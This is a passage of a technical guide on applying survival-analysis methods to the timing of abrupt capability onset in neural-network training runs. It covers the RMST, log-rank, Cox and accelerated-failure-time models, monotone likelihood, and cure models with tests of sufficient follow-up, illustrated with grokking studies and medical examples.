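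Unequal groups make the problem worse. Rappoport and Shamir randomly divided 621 patients into three groups of ten and one large group. The approximation gave p ≤ 0.05 more than 8% of the time, although the groups differed only by chance. An experiment with many control seeds and only a few treated ones has a similar imbalance.

A permutation test needs enough runs to produce a small p-value. With three runs per arm, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.1, even if every control run learns before every treated run. With four runs per arm, it is 2/70, or about 0.03. The test must also shuffle labels the way treatments were originally assigned. If a researcher randomised treatments within each data split, the test may only shuffle labels within each split.

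### Restricted mean onset time

A p-value doesn't give the size of a shift, but the RMST does, in training steps. For a horizon L, it is the mean of the onset or L, whichever comes first:

RMST(L) = mean of min(T, L) = area under S(t) from 0 to L.

During the first 20,000 steps, the average time a run spends without the capability is (4 + 6 + 7 + 9 + 12 + 20)/6 = 9.7 thousand steps in the control arm and 15.7 thousand in the treated arm, a difference of 6,000 steps. If some runs stopped early, the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve over the same period replaces the simple average.

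The difference depends on L. With L = 12, it is only 2.8. If all four unfinished runs stayed flat until step 40,000, the difference with L = 40 would be 12.7. A researcher who chooses L after seeing the curves can therefore make the difference larger or smaller. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Klinglmüller, Fellinger and colleagues, 2025) suggests fixing L in advance when a trial is meant to confirm an effect.

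With only six runs per arm, the usual large-sample formula makes an inconclusive result look significant. It gives the difference of 6.0 a standard error of 2.9 and a p-value of 0.04, whereas a permutation test gives a p-value of 94/924, or 0.10.

### A study of 960 runs

In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) used the RMST to study why a published recipe called Sphere+Fourier makes small transformers grok sooner. Their study covered 960 training runs on modular arithmetic. The recipe rescales the network's internal vectors to length one after each operation, which places them on a sphere. It also initialises the representations of numbers with sine and cosine waves, normalises the output weights, multiplies the outputs by ten and turns off weight decay.

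The main comparison used 100 of the runs. Hampton and colleagues combined five data splits with five model seeds and trained all 25 combinations with and without the recipe, in both one-layer and two-layer networks. They continued every run to epoch 50,000 and tested the network every 200 epochs. The onset was the first test with more than 95% accuracy on held-out data, a criterion they had preregistered.

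| Recipe and layers | Runs that learned | Mean onset of those runs | RMST | Runs that later relapsed | Runs above 95% at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, one | 8 of 25 | 37,350 | 45,952 | 0 | 8 |
| Sphere+Fourier, one | 25 of 25 | 768 | 768 | 1 | 25 |
| Baseline, two | 25 of 25 | 18,368 | 18,368 | 22 | 23 |
| Sphere+Fourier, two | 25 of 25 | 1,608 | 1,608 | 7 | 20 |

With one layer, the mean onset of the successful baseline runs leaves out the 17 that did not learn. The RMST includes them but counts them only up to epoch 50,000, so the difference of 45,184 epochs between the arms is smaller than the recipe's true average advantage in these runs.

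The 25 differences are not independent, because in each arm, five runs use each data split and five use each model seed. Hampton and colleagues allowed for this with a two-factor bootstrap. They drew five splits and five model seeds at random with replacement, kept all 25 combinations and recalculated the average difference. They repeated this procedure 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results lay between 39,480 and 49,128 epochs. If the 25 differences had been independent, the interval would have been roughly 42,300 to 48,100 epochs, about 40% narrower.

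Even the wider interval is based on only five splits, whose average advantages ranged from 37,360 to 48,960 epochs. Five splits are still enough to show a large effect on tasks like this one. With two layers, the advantage was 16,760 epochs, with an interval from 13,552 to 19,936.

An early onset doesn't mean a capability will last. Among the two-layer networks, 22 baseline runs fell back to 95% or below at some later test, compared with seven Sphere+Fourier runs, even though the Sphere+Fourier runs had learned earlier and so had more time to relapse. Most of the relapsing baseline runs also got worse on their training data, whereas six of the seven Sphere+Fourier runs got worse only on held-out data.

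Yet fewer Sphere+Fourier runs than baseline runs were above the threshold at the end, 20 against 23. In four matched pairs only the baseline run ended above the threshold, and in one only the Sphere+Fourier run did. If neither recipe is better, a split at least that uneven happens 38% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. Hampton and colleagues decided to analyse relapses only after seeing how the runs had ended, so these results need confirmation. Stopping each run once it had learned would have hidden every relapse.

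Another 160 runs, all without the sine and cosine waves, covered the 16 on/off combinations of four parts of the recipe. With weight decay on, successful networks without the sphere took 8 to 37 times as long to learn as matching networks with it. But some networks on the sphere had not learned by epoch 50,000, and others learned without it, so the sphere was neither sufficient nor necessary.

A single unfinished run can reverse a comparison. In one setting, nine of ten runs learned, at epoch 911 on average. In a second, which differed only in multiplying the outputs by ten, all ten learned, at epoch 1,240 on average. The second setting has the lower RMST, 1,240 against 5,820, even though the successful runs in the first learned sooner on average.

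Most of that 5,820 comes from the one unfinished run. With a horizon of 10,000 epochs, the RMST would be 1,820, and with a horizon of 100,000 it would be 10,820 if that run stayed flat. An RMST is therefore much easier to interpret when reported with the number of unfinished runs. However, one failure in ten against none is very weak evidence that the first setting is less reliable.

The complete recipe did not always help, and only one run in ten learned subtraction with it. In networks with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers, no Sphere+Fourier run learned by epoch 50,000, although some baseline runs did. The same intervention can therefore speed up learning in shallow networks but delay or prevent it in deep ones.

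### When the curves cross

The log-rank test has the best chance of detecting a real effect when the intervention multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout training. It does worse when the effect begins late, and worse still when the effect changes direction. The survival curves may then cross, and the early and late differences partly cancel out.

In a second invented example, the control runs learn at 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13. Three treated runs learn earlier, at 2, 4 and 6. The other three are slower: two learn at 14 and 17, and one has not learned by 20. The RMST is 10.5 in both arms. If we compare every treated run with every control run, the treated run learns first in half of the pairs, so a Mann–Whitney test also shows no difference. The log-rank test gives χ² = 0.85 and p = 0.36.

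With ten times as many runs in the same pattern, the log-rank statistic would rise above 8, which is clearly significant, but the RMST difference would still be zero however many runs there were. Dormuth, Liu and colleagues (2022) warn of this weakness of the RMST in *Which test for crossing survival curves?*. An intervention that helps half of the seeds and harms the other half is very different from one that does nothing, but you can see the difference only in the curves themselves or in a measure of spread.

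Survival curves usually cross because event times vary more in one group than in the other, according to *Crossing survival curves*. This could happen in reinforcement learning, where changing the number of rollouts can change the spread of onsets as well as their mean. The paper also covers a test that directly compares the spread of the two groups.

Peto and colleagues show that when curves cross, a log-rank test can favour either group or neither. They advise dividing the follow-up into periods and comparing O with E in each. The dividing point should come from the treatment schedule or from the combined curve of both groups, because looking at the two curves separately makes it easy to find a period in which one group happens to be ahead. If an intervention acts only during the first 5,000 steps, step 5,000 is a natural dividing point.

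Weighted log-rank tests are another option. They multiply the difference between observed and expected onsets at each step by a weight such as

w(t) = S(t)^ρ × [1 − S(t)]^γ,

where S(t) is estimated from both arms together, just before step t. Setting ρ = 1 and γ = 0 emphasises early onsets, while ρ = 0 and γ = 1 emphasises late ones. A researcher who doesn't know which to expect can use the MaxCombo test, which takes the largest of several weighted statistics and corrects the p-value for having tried several.

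Klinglmüller and colleagues compared many such methods on simulated trials with late, crossing and otherwise changing effects. They published their protocol before programming the simulations. Weighted log-rank tests typically had more power. Tests of the RMST had less in most scenarios, but they measured an effect that is easier to interpret.

A significant result from a weighted test can also be misleading. An intervention might raise the hazard for a short period even though the share of runs that have learned is never higher in the treated group than in the control group. A test that emphasises that period could still give a significant result in the intervention's favour.

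A weighted test can also miss a real difference. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* reports simulations in which the curves crossed early. With 60% of the event times censored, four of the tests detected the difference only 2–8% of the time, close to the 5% expected if the curves were identical. Three of the four emphasise early events, which made them insensitive to the later difference.

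Dormuth and colleagues compared eleven tests on data from 18 cancer trials with crossing curves. They had selected only trials in which the ordinary log-rank test found no significant difference, so its failure to detect any is not evidence that it is worse than the others. The most sensitive test, which combines several weighted tests, found a difference in eight trials, MaxCombo in seven and the two plain RMST tests in three each. Nobody knows in how many of these trials the treatments really differed, so the counts don't show which test is most accurate.

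Dormuth and colleagues also advise against testing whether the hazards are proportional and then using the result to choose the main test, because the extra test adds another chance of error. They recommend choosing a test from the start that can handle both cases. No test can detect a difference between the curves that would appear only after the horizon.

### A template from seizure research

*Striatal Optogenetic Modulation Shifts Seizure Onset Timing* (Nanda, 2026) reanalysed public data on how soon rodents had a prolonged seizure after receiving a drug. The original researchers had used light to activate neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, in one group of animals and to inhibit them in another. Each group had its own controls.

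Nanda's order of analysis would work well for training runs. The first step was to repeat the original Mann–Whitney test to check that the data were the same. The main comparison was a log-rank test, and Nanda checked its p-value with 2,000 random shuffles of the labels. Nanda then estimated the effect size as a hazard ratio, the factor by which the intervention multiplies the hazard.

| Step | Activation (9 animals, 11 controls) | Inhibition (9 animals, 8 controls) |
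| --- | --- | --- |
| Mann–Whitney test, original | p = 0.0125 | p = 0.0025 |
| Mann–Whitney test, repeated | p = 0.0151 | p = 0.0025 |
| Log-rank test | p = 0.023 | p = 0.0011 |
| Log-rank test with shuffled labels | p = 0.035 | p = 0.0010 |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | 0.34 (0.13–0.90) | 9.2 (1.9–44) |

Activation delayed seizures and inhibition hastened them. For activation, the shuffled p-value is 50% larger than the approximate one, although Nanda considers the shuffled and approximate values close. Random error can't easily explain a gap of that size with 2,000 shuffles, so the approximate p-value was probably a little too small. An exact test would have been feasible, since there are only 167,960 ways to divide 20 animals into groups of 9 and 11.

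Nanda repeated the log-rank test with each animal left out in turn. The p-value for inhibition was always below 0.003. The p-value for activation rose above 0.05 in two of 20 cases, so that result depends partly on individual animals. One activated animal took 5,400 seconds to have a seizure, compared with a median of 692 seconds for its group. The same check takes little compute for training runs and is most useful when one very late seed may explain an apparent delay.

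Every animal had a seizure, so these data didn't strictly require survival methods. Nanda already knew the original result and added several of the checks in response to reviewers. The reanalysis is therefore more useful as a template than as new evidence about seizures.

The median time to a seizure was 692 seconds with activation and 640 with inhibition, so the two treated groups hardly differed. The effects appear only when each group is compared with its own controls, whose medians were 466 and 880.5 seconds respectively. Nanda kept the two control groups separate because they came from different experimental batches. Training runs made with different code or hardware may differ in the same way, which would make old control runs a poor substitute for new ones.

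## In what units should a shift be reported?

Five of the six control runs in the previous section learned, at 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12 thousand steps, and the sixth had not learned by 20 thousand. Three of the treated runs learned, at 8, 11 and 15 thousand steps, and the other three had not learned when training ended. The difference in restricted mean onset time (RMST) gives the shift in steps. Two standard models estimate it as a ratio instead.

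| Unit | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in RMST up to step 20,000 | 6,000 steps | 300 to 11,700 |
| Hazard ratio | 0.32 | 0.08 to 1.4 |
| Time ratio | 2.1 | 1.0 to 4.4 |

The hazard ratio means that, at any step, a treated run that had not yet learned was about a third as likely to learn as a control run that had not yet learned. The time ratio means that each onset came about 2.1 times as late as it would have without the intervention. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they rely on approximations meant for larger samples.

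### The two models

The hazard ratio comes from the Cox model, which Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part II*, describe as the most common regression model for survival data in medicine:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) exp(βx).

Here x is 1 for a treated run and 0 for a control, h₀(t) is the hazard in the control arm, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. The control hazard can rise and fall in any way, but the treated hazard must always be the same multiple of it.

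To estimate the ratio r = exp(β), the method calculates the probability at each onset that the run that learned would be next. Just before the first onset, six runs in each arm have not yet learned, so the probability that a given control run is next is 1/(6 + 6r). The estimate is the value of r that maximizes the product of these probabilities over all eight onsets.

The calculation uses only the order of the onsets, as the log-rank test does. If the last treated onset had come at step 19,000 instead of 15,000, the hazard ratio would still be 0.32. A hazard ratio therefore doesn't measure how many steps an intervention delays onset by.

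The time ratio comes from the accelerated failure time model:

log T = μ + βx + σε.

The term ε is random variation between runs. It follows a standard distribution, such as the normal, and σ sets its size. The time ratio is exp(β), and it is the same for fast and slow runs. In a lung cancer trial described by Bradburn and colleagues, adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy gave a time ratio of 1.91. The predicted median time to relapse was about 16 months with chemotherapy and 8 without. They consider a time ratio arguably easier to interpret than a hazard ratio. A delay gives a time ratio above 1 but a hazard ratio below 1, so β usually has opposite signs in the two models.

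Fitting this model requires a distribution for the onsets. A run that learns at step t contributes the probability density f(t) to the likelihood, and a run still unfinished at horizon L contributes S(L). If onsets are log-normal, the logarithms of these contributions are

learned at t: −log(tσ) − ½ log(2π) − (log t − μ − βx)² / (2σ²),

unfinished at L: log[1 − Φ((log L − μ − βx) / σ)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the twelve runs, the best fit has a median onset of 8,900 steps in the control arm and 18,700 in the treated arm. It gives a control run a 9% chance of being unfinished at step 20,000 and a treated run a 46% chance, reasonably close to the observed one in six and three in six. Leaving out the four unfinished runs would reduce the time ratio from 2.1 to 1.5.

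The model also works when an onset is known only to lie between two checkpoints. Botanists have the same problem when a plant flowers between two observations, and *Interval-Censored Survival Analysis of Grapevine Phenology* (2025) handles it this way, reporting weather effects as time ratios.

### Why the hazard ratio changes during training

A network can't grok before it has had time to fit its training data. Suppose that no control run can grok before step 2,000, and that the hazard is constant from then on, with an average further wait of 4,000 steps. An intervention delays every onset by 3,000 steps. Between steps 2,000 and 5,000, only control runs can grok, so the hazard ratio is 0. After step 5,000, the ratio is 1.

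The Cox model averages over these two periods, so its estimate depends on when training stops. Even with unlimited seeds, the estimate would be 0.38 if training stopped at 8,000 steps and 0.53 if every run continued until it learned. The time ratio also varies. It is 2.5 for the earliest possible onset, which moves from 2,000 to 5,000 steps, but 1.15 for an onset at 20,000, which moves to 23,000. Of the three measures, only the difference in steps is the same for every run, at 3,000.

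An intervention that multiplies every onset by the same factor also makes the hazard ratio change during training. For example, if onsets are log-normal with a median of 10,000 steps and σ = 0.2 (a CV of about 20%), and the intervention makes every onset 50% later, the hazard ratio is 0.01 at step 8,000, 0.07 at step 10,000, 0.33 at step 15,000 and 0.51 at step 20,000.

A constant hazard ratio makes more sense when learning depends on a lucky event and the intervention changes only how often that event happens. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, learning occurs 60 steps after the first rollout that shows a rewarded behaviour. Doubling the number of rollouts per step almost exactly doubles the hazard at every step after step 60, because the 60-step delay is the same in both arms.

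Small experiments rarely reveal whether the ratio is constant. Nanda ran a standard check on the seizure data and found no significant violation in either comparison, but warned that the check has little power with 8 to 11 animals per group. Reasoning about how the intervention works is safer than relying on such a check.

For grokking, the first-passage formula of Truong and colleagues, delay ≈ log(V_mem/V\*)/(2κηλ), suggests that the appropriate unit depends on what caused the shift. If nothing else changes, halving the learning rate η or the weight decay λ should double the delay, however long it was. Doubling V_mem, the sum of the squared weights when the model has fitted the training data, should instead add a fixed number of steps. This would be about 1,400 steps with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and the κ of 0.24 that Truong and colleagues measured for one-layer transformers.

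Their data support the multiplicative part much better. The theory predicts an exponent of 1 for both the learning rate and the weight decay, and their regressions gave 1.02 for the learning rate and 1.26 for the weight decay. The regression on the logarithm of the norm ratio explained only 8% of the variation, so the prediction of a fixed number of extra steps is much less certain.

### When the hazard ratio is infinite

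Strong interventions cause a different problem for the Cox model. Suppose four treated runs learn at 1, 2, 3 and 4 thousand steps and four controls at 5, 6, 7 and 8 thousand. The part of the Cox likelihood that depends on r is

r/(4r + 4) × r/(3r + 4) × r/(2r + 4) × r/(r + 4).

The four later onsets add no information about r, because only control runs are left by then. Every other factor in the likelihood grows with r, so the likelihood has no maximum and approaches 1/24 as r increases.

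| Hazard ratio r | Likelihood as a share of its limit |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Statisticians call this monotone likelihood. It also happens when every time in one arm is censored because no run learned before the horizon, which *Adjusted score functions for monotone likelihood in the Cox regression model* (2020) describes as the more frequent cause. If an experiment suppressed a transition completely, the estimated hazard ratio would therefore be zero.

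In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) trained two-layer transformers on modular addition for up to 6,000 steps. Every run with a weight decay of 2 learned before any run with a weight decay of 1. The estimated hazard ratio is therefore infinite, even though the effect is moderate, with the mean onset falling from 3,398 steps to 1,528, a ratio of 0.45. In a smaller one-layer network, the stronger weight decay apparently kept runs from generalising within the 6,000 steps, which would make the hazard ratio zero.

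Software often stops at a very large hazard ratio instead of reporting infinity. In an example from SAS, a maker of statistical software, a variable constructed to cause this problem predicts the order of events perfectly and has a hazard ratio of 25,183,399. Its standard error is also very large, so its p-value is 0.987, and someone who looked only at the p-value would dismiss the variable.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty that David Firth introduced for other models in 1993 and that Heinze and Schemper (2001), in *A solution to the problem of monotone likelihood in Cox regression*, adapted to the Cox model. The method maximises

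log L(β) + ½ log I(β),

where L is the Cox likelihood and I is the information, a measure of how sharply the likelihood curves at β. As β goes to infinity, the likelihood flattens, I falls to zero and the penalty outweighs the last small gains in likelihood.

For the eight runs above, the penalised hazard ratio is about 19, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to roughly 2,600. This interval contains every ratio whose penalised likelihood is close enough to the maximum. Heinze and Schemper found such intervals often preferable to the usual interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The interval is wide because the data put almost no upper limit on the ratio. The data still show that the treated runs learn sooner, and a permutation test supports this (p = 2/70).

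The time ratio can be estimated for the same eight runs because the log-normal model uses the onset times and not just their order. It is 0.35, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.75. This estimate too diverges if no run in one arm learns. *On estimation for accelerated failure time models* (Alam, Rahman and Bari, 2022) recommends Firth's penalty for these models when the sample has 50 or fewer observations or when most are censored, which would include almost every experiment on abrupt learning. The penalty can distort μ and σ, so the paper suggests re-estimating them without it before predicting a survival curve.

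### Choosing a distribution

The exponential, Weibull and log-normal distributions imply very different things about a run that has not learned yet. With exponential onsets, the hazard is constant, so a run that has waited 40,000 steps is no closer to learning than a new one. The Weibull hazard is

h(t) = (k/b)(t/b)^(k − 1),

where b sets the time scale and k the shape. It rises throughout training if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1, and is constant if k = 1. A log-normal hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak and then slowly falls back towards zero.

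The table gives the hazard per 1,000 steps for three distributions, each with a median onset of 10,000 steps. In both the Weibull and log-normal distributions, 90% of runs learn by step 20,000.

| Step | Exponential | Weibull | Log-normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 20,000 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

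An exponential distribution that starts at step 0 describes grokking poorly, because it assigns the same hazard from the first step, when networks have barely begun to fit the training data. It also implies a CV of 100%, far above the 8% to 18% typical of easy grokking settings. It could still describe the wait for a lucky discovery in reinforcement learning, if the wait is counted from the first step at which an onset is possible.

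The Weibull is the one family in which both ratios can be constant. They are related by

hazard ratio = (time ratio)^(−k).

This is why hazard ratios from different experiments are hard to compare. If k = 1, a 50% delay gives a hazard ratio of 0.67. If k = 5, which corresponds to a CV of 23%, the same delay gives 0.13. An intervention can therefore appear much stronger on one task than on another only because learning times vary less across seeds on that task.

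The usual way to choose between fitted distributions is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. Lower is better. For the twelve runs at the start of this section, the results are:

| Distribution | AIC | Time ratio | Treated runs unfinished at step 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 65.2 | 2.7 | 4% |
| Weibull | 64.2 | 2.0 | 0.0004% |
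| Log-normal | 61.6 | 2.1 | 0.3% |

The log-normal fits best, but a lead of 2.6 over the Weibull is weak evidence. The choice hardly affects the time ratio, which is 2.0 for one and 2.1 for the other. The predictions for step 100,000 differ greatly because they depend on the assumed shape of the tail, where there are no data. A fitted curve is therefore reasonable for summarising a shift within the horizon but poor for predicting what happens long after it.

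### What solver run times suggest

Computer scientists have much more data on a similar question, how long a randomised program takes to solve a logical formula. Lorenz and Wörz (2022) studied solvers that start from a random assignment of true and false and then flip one variable at a time, in *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*. They gave the solvers many logically equivalent versions of each problem, and the difficulty of these versions followed a nearly log-normal distribution. But when Krüger and colleagues did something similar with solvers that learn from dead ends, the distribution of run times had several peaks and was fitted well by mixtures of Weibull distributions.

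So even two kinds of program for the same task can need different distributions, and there is little reason to expect one to suit all abrupt learning. Krüger and colleagues also had 5,000 variants of each problem for their main solver, whereas a training experiment may have 20 seeds. Lorenz and Wörz warn that the popular Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions, is nearly useless in the tails. The very late runs are in the tail, so a distribution can pass the test and still fit them badly.

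The distribution also matters for deciding whether to continue a slow run or restart with a new seed. *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) shows that, if the hazard converges to a limit, a distribution is long-tailed exactly when that limit is zero. When the distribution is long-tailed in this way, a run that has waited long enough is less promising than a new one. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, proves that log-normal run times always have a restart time that lowers the mean, but finds the gain marginal for σ up to about 0.8. If run times are exponential, restarting makes no difference.

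The σ fitted to the twelve runs is 0.61, and the 18% CV of the first-passage experiment corresponds to a σ of about 0.18. Restarting would therefore gain little in either case if the onsets are log-normal. Multiplying all run times by a constant doesn't change whether restarts help, so an intervention with a constant time ratio wouldn't either.

### A study of weight spectra

Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, applied a censored log-normal model to a sudden change in the spectrum of a neural network's weight matrix, meaning the eigenvalues of the matrix multiplied by its own transpose. In a newly initialised network, these eigenvalues form a compact group. A large first training step can push one far above the rest, and further training may spread the whole group into a heavy tail, with many more large values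 than before. Some researchers use such tails as a sign of how well a network has learned.

Liu trained two-layer networks to imitate a fixed function of random inputs. The study covers 330 runs, with five seeds and a range of learning rates. The main experiment used input dimensions d of 200, 500 and 1,000. The onset is the first checkpoint at which the spectrum passes four tests for a heavy tail. Many runs never passed them and entered the model as right-censored.

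The simpler model predicts the onset from Δ₁, the gap between the largest eigenvalue and the rest after the first step. Adding the logarithm of d reduced the AIC from 706.62 to 628.70. With one extra parameter, this corresponds to a rise of about 40 in the log-likelihood, a huge improvement on paper. Among the runs that reached an onset, Liu fitted

T ≈ C Δ₁^(−0.626) d^(0.772),

which explains 68% of the variation in log T. At a given gap, doubling the dimension would multiply the onset by 2^0.772, or about 1.7. Doubling the gap at a given dimension would multiply it by about 0.65.

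These exponents come from a regression that leaves out the unfinished runs, although Liu notes that this favours fast runs with large gaps. The effect of dimension has the same direction in the censored model. The AIC comparison treats the runs as independent, but d takes only three values in the main experiment, and runs with the same settings differ only in their seed, so the evidence for the effect of dimension is probably weaker than the AIC drop of 78 suggests. Both models are log-normal, so the drop isn't evidence that the log-normal is the right distribution.

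The study gives little evidence about the effect of changing the gap or the dimension d alone. The network's width and the number of training examples grew in proportion to d, so any of the three could explain the later onsets. The first training step produces the gap. A higher learning rate enlarges it but also changes every later step, so enlarging the gap some other way might not make the onset earlier.

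The closest thing to an intervention is a comparison of optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, at the two larger dimensions. Adam gave similar results with and without weak weight decay, while ordinary gradient descent and a variant that uses only the sign of each gradient never reached an onset. Both the hazard ratio and the time ratio would diverge if either of these were compared with Adam. A heavy tail is also not itself a capability, and test error didn't fall steadily as the tails became heavier, so an earlier onset would not necessarily produce a better network.

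### Matching the unit to the purpose

The difference in steps is the most useful unit for deciding how long to train. Reports should give the control arm's typical onset alongside it, because 6,000 extra steps quadruple the learning time of a network that normally learns at step 2,000 but add only about 1% for one that normally learns at step 500,000.

The time ratio is the better default for comparing tasks or model sizes, and for testing theories in which an intervention speeds up or slows down the whole process. It should be reported with the distribution assumed and the result under at least one other distribution. If the fast and slow runs shift by clearly different factors, a single time ratio is misleading, and the shifts at, say, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles describe the effect better.

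A hazard ratio suits questions about the chance of learning at each step, such as whether more rollouts make a discovery more likely. A report should also include the survival curves and the range of steps in which both arms still had runs that had not learned. If every run in one arm learns before any run in the other, the report should give the penalised estimate of the hazard ratio and its interval together with a time ratio or a difference in steps, because the hazard ratio alone does not show how far apart in time the arms were.

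Whatever the unit, readers also need an interval, the onset criterion, the horizon, and the number of finished and unfinished runs in each arm. In a larger network that Wang and colleagues tested, the runs that learned did so at step 1,389 on average with the stronger weight decay and 2,485 with the weaker. Average final accuracy on held-out data was only 53% and 61% respectively, so some runs in both arms had evidently failed to generalise, and the apparent speed-up is only among the runs that learned.

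## How can a suppressed transition be told from a late one?

A run that hasn't learned the capability by the horizon may be about to learn it, may need ten times as long, or may never learn it, and its curve can look the same in all three cases. The onset times of other runs in the same arm give some indication of which case is likely. If no run in the arm has learned the capability, the data only put an upper bound on the probability that a run learns it by the horizon.

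### The mixture cure model

Doctors face the same question when a patient has not relapsed by the end of a study. The standard tool is the mixture cure model, which has the same form as the earlier formula for the never-learning share π:

S(t) = π + (1 − π) S_u(t).

S_u is the survival function of the runs that eventually learn. If π and S_u are both known, the probability that a run still unfinished at step t will never learn is

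π / [π + (1 − π) S_u(t)].

Suppose 20% of runs never learn and the onset times of the rest are log-normal, with a median of 10,000 steps and σ = 0.33. A run that has not learned by step 10,000 then has a 33% chance of never learning. The chance rises to 70% if it still has not learned by step 15,000, and to 93% by step 20,000.

In practice, π and S_u have to be estimated from the same unfinished experiment. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, describe the difficulty for medical records. Without event times, the data determine only a product, which for training runs is

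share that learned by horizon L = (1 − π) × [1 − S_u(L)].

If 30% of runs have learned, perhaps only 30% can learn and all of them did so in time, or perhaps every run can learn and 70% are late.

Onset times help, but they don't remove the ambiguity. Suppose 30% of runs are still unfinished at the horizon. For any value of π from 0 to 0.3, setting

S_u(t) = [S(t) − π] / (1 − π)

reproduces the observed curve exactly at every step up to L. The data therefore put an upper limit on π but no lower limit, unless one assumes how S_u continues after the horizon.

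The treated arm of the earlier twelve-run example shows how much that assumption matters. Three runs learned, at 8,000, 11,000 and 15,000 steps, and three had not learned by step 20,000. The table compares two log-normal fits to these six runs.

| Assumption | π | Median onset of eventual learners | σ | Chance that none of the three unfinished runs learns by step 40,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
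| Every run learns | 0 | 18,800 | 0.62 | 1.5% |
| Some runs may never learn | 49% | 11,100 | 0.27 | 96% |

The second model raises twice the log-likelihood by only 1.5, less than the AIC's penalty of 2 for an extra parameter. So the data at step 20,000 aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Training the three unfinished runs for another 20,000 steps each would probably be enough, although an even longer tail would still be possible.

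The share of seeds that never learn doesn't identify which seeds are incapable of learning. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), 86 of 100 seeds grokked a small addition task on a CPU and 85 did on a GPU, but 19 seeds grokked on only one of the two.

### When has training gone on long enough?

Follow-up is sufficient if it lasts at least until the latest possible onset among eventual learners. The flat end of the Kaplan–Meier curve then estimates π. If follow-up ends earlier, the estimate is too high because it counts late learners as never-learners.

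Maller and Zhou formulated this condition in the 1990s and proposed tests based on the length of the flat stretch. *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data* (Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar, 2021) derives the distribution of one of those test statistics. The test measures the gap between the last event and the longest follow-up, then counts the events in a window of the same length just before the last event. If events were still happening when the study ended, the gap will usually be short and the window will contain few events. In that case, the chance of counting k or more events is (3/4)^k in large samples. The paper gives a 5% threshold of 9.41, but a count of 10 has a p-value of 0.056, so the count must reach 11 to be significant at that level.

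Among 4,248 patients with one type of brain tumour, the last recorded death came 435 months after diagnosis and the longest follow-up was 503 months, so the curve ended with a flat stretch of 68 months. But the 68 months before the last death contained only three other deaths, so the test gave p = 0.42 and did not establish that the remaining patients were cured, even with 42 years of follow-up.

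The answer was clearer for a leukaemia trial. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 261 patients, with the last event at 4.6 years and follow-up to 7.3 years. There were 19 events in the window, well above the threshold, and an estimated 32% of patients were long-term survivors.

In the treated arm above, the gap is 5,000 steps, and the window from step 10,000 to 15,000 contains one other onset, which is no evidence of sufficient follow-up. An arm needs at least 12 learners to be able to pass the test, and most experiments on abrupt learning have fewer per arm.

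The (3/4)^k formula also assumes that observation ends at different times for different subjects. If all runs stop at the same horizon and onsets continue at a steady rate until then, the chance of k or more onsets in the window is (1/2)^k, so five are enough. Both versions are too lenient when onsets are becoming less frequent, because the earlier window then contains more of them. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, saw this in simulations where late events always remained possible, yet the test of Maller and colleagues declared follow-up sufficient far more than 5% of the time.

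Yuen and Musta propose a more practical definition, in which follow-up is sufficient if, say, fewer than 1% of the eventual learners would learn after the horizon. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, turn a similar definition into a required horizon by finding the time at which S_u falls to the chosen tolerance. For log-normal onsets and a 1% tolerance, this is

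L = median × exp(2.33σ).

With a median of 10,000 steps, the horizon has to be about 21,500 steps if σ is 0.33, 41,000 if σ is 0.61, and 102,000 if σ is 1. The median and σ must be those of the treated arm, so a tenfold delay makes each horizon ten times as long.

Another test starts from the opposite assumption, that follow-up is sufficient, and looks for evidence against it. Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2023), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*, compare the share of events observed by the end with an extrapolated share. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the shares at three equally spaced times, the last of them the horizon, the extrapolated share is

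F₁ + (F₂ − F₁)² / (2F₂ − F₁ − F₃).

Suppose 40% of runs have learned by step 30,000, 60% by step 40,000 and 70% by step 50,000. The second gain is half the first. If the gains keep halving, the share will level off at 80%, matching the formula. The never-learning share would then be 20%, rather than the 30% that had not learned by step 50,000. The test checks whether this 10-point difference is larger than chance would produce.

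Testing whether follow-up was sufficient takes a lot of data. In one set of simulations with 400 subjects, 30% of them cured, Xie and colleagues detected insufficient follow-up only 13% to 65% of the time. With twenty seeds, a non-significant result would be almost no evidence that follow-up was sufficient. Yuen and Musta recommend assuming insufficient follow-up when in doubt, because wrongly assuming sufficient follow-up does more harm.

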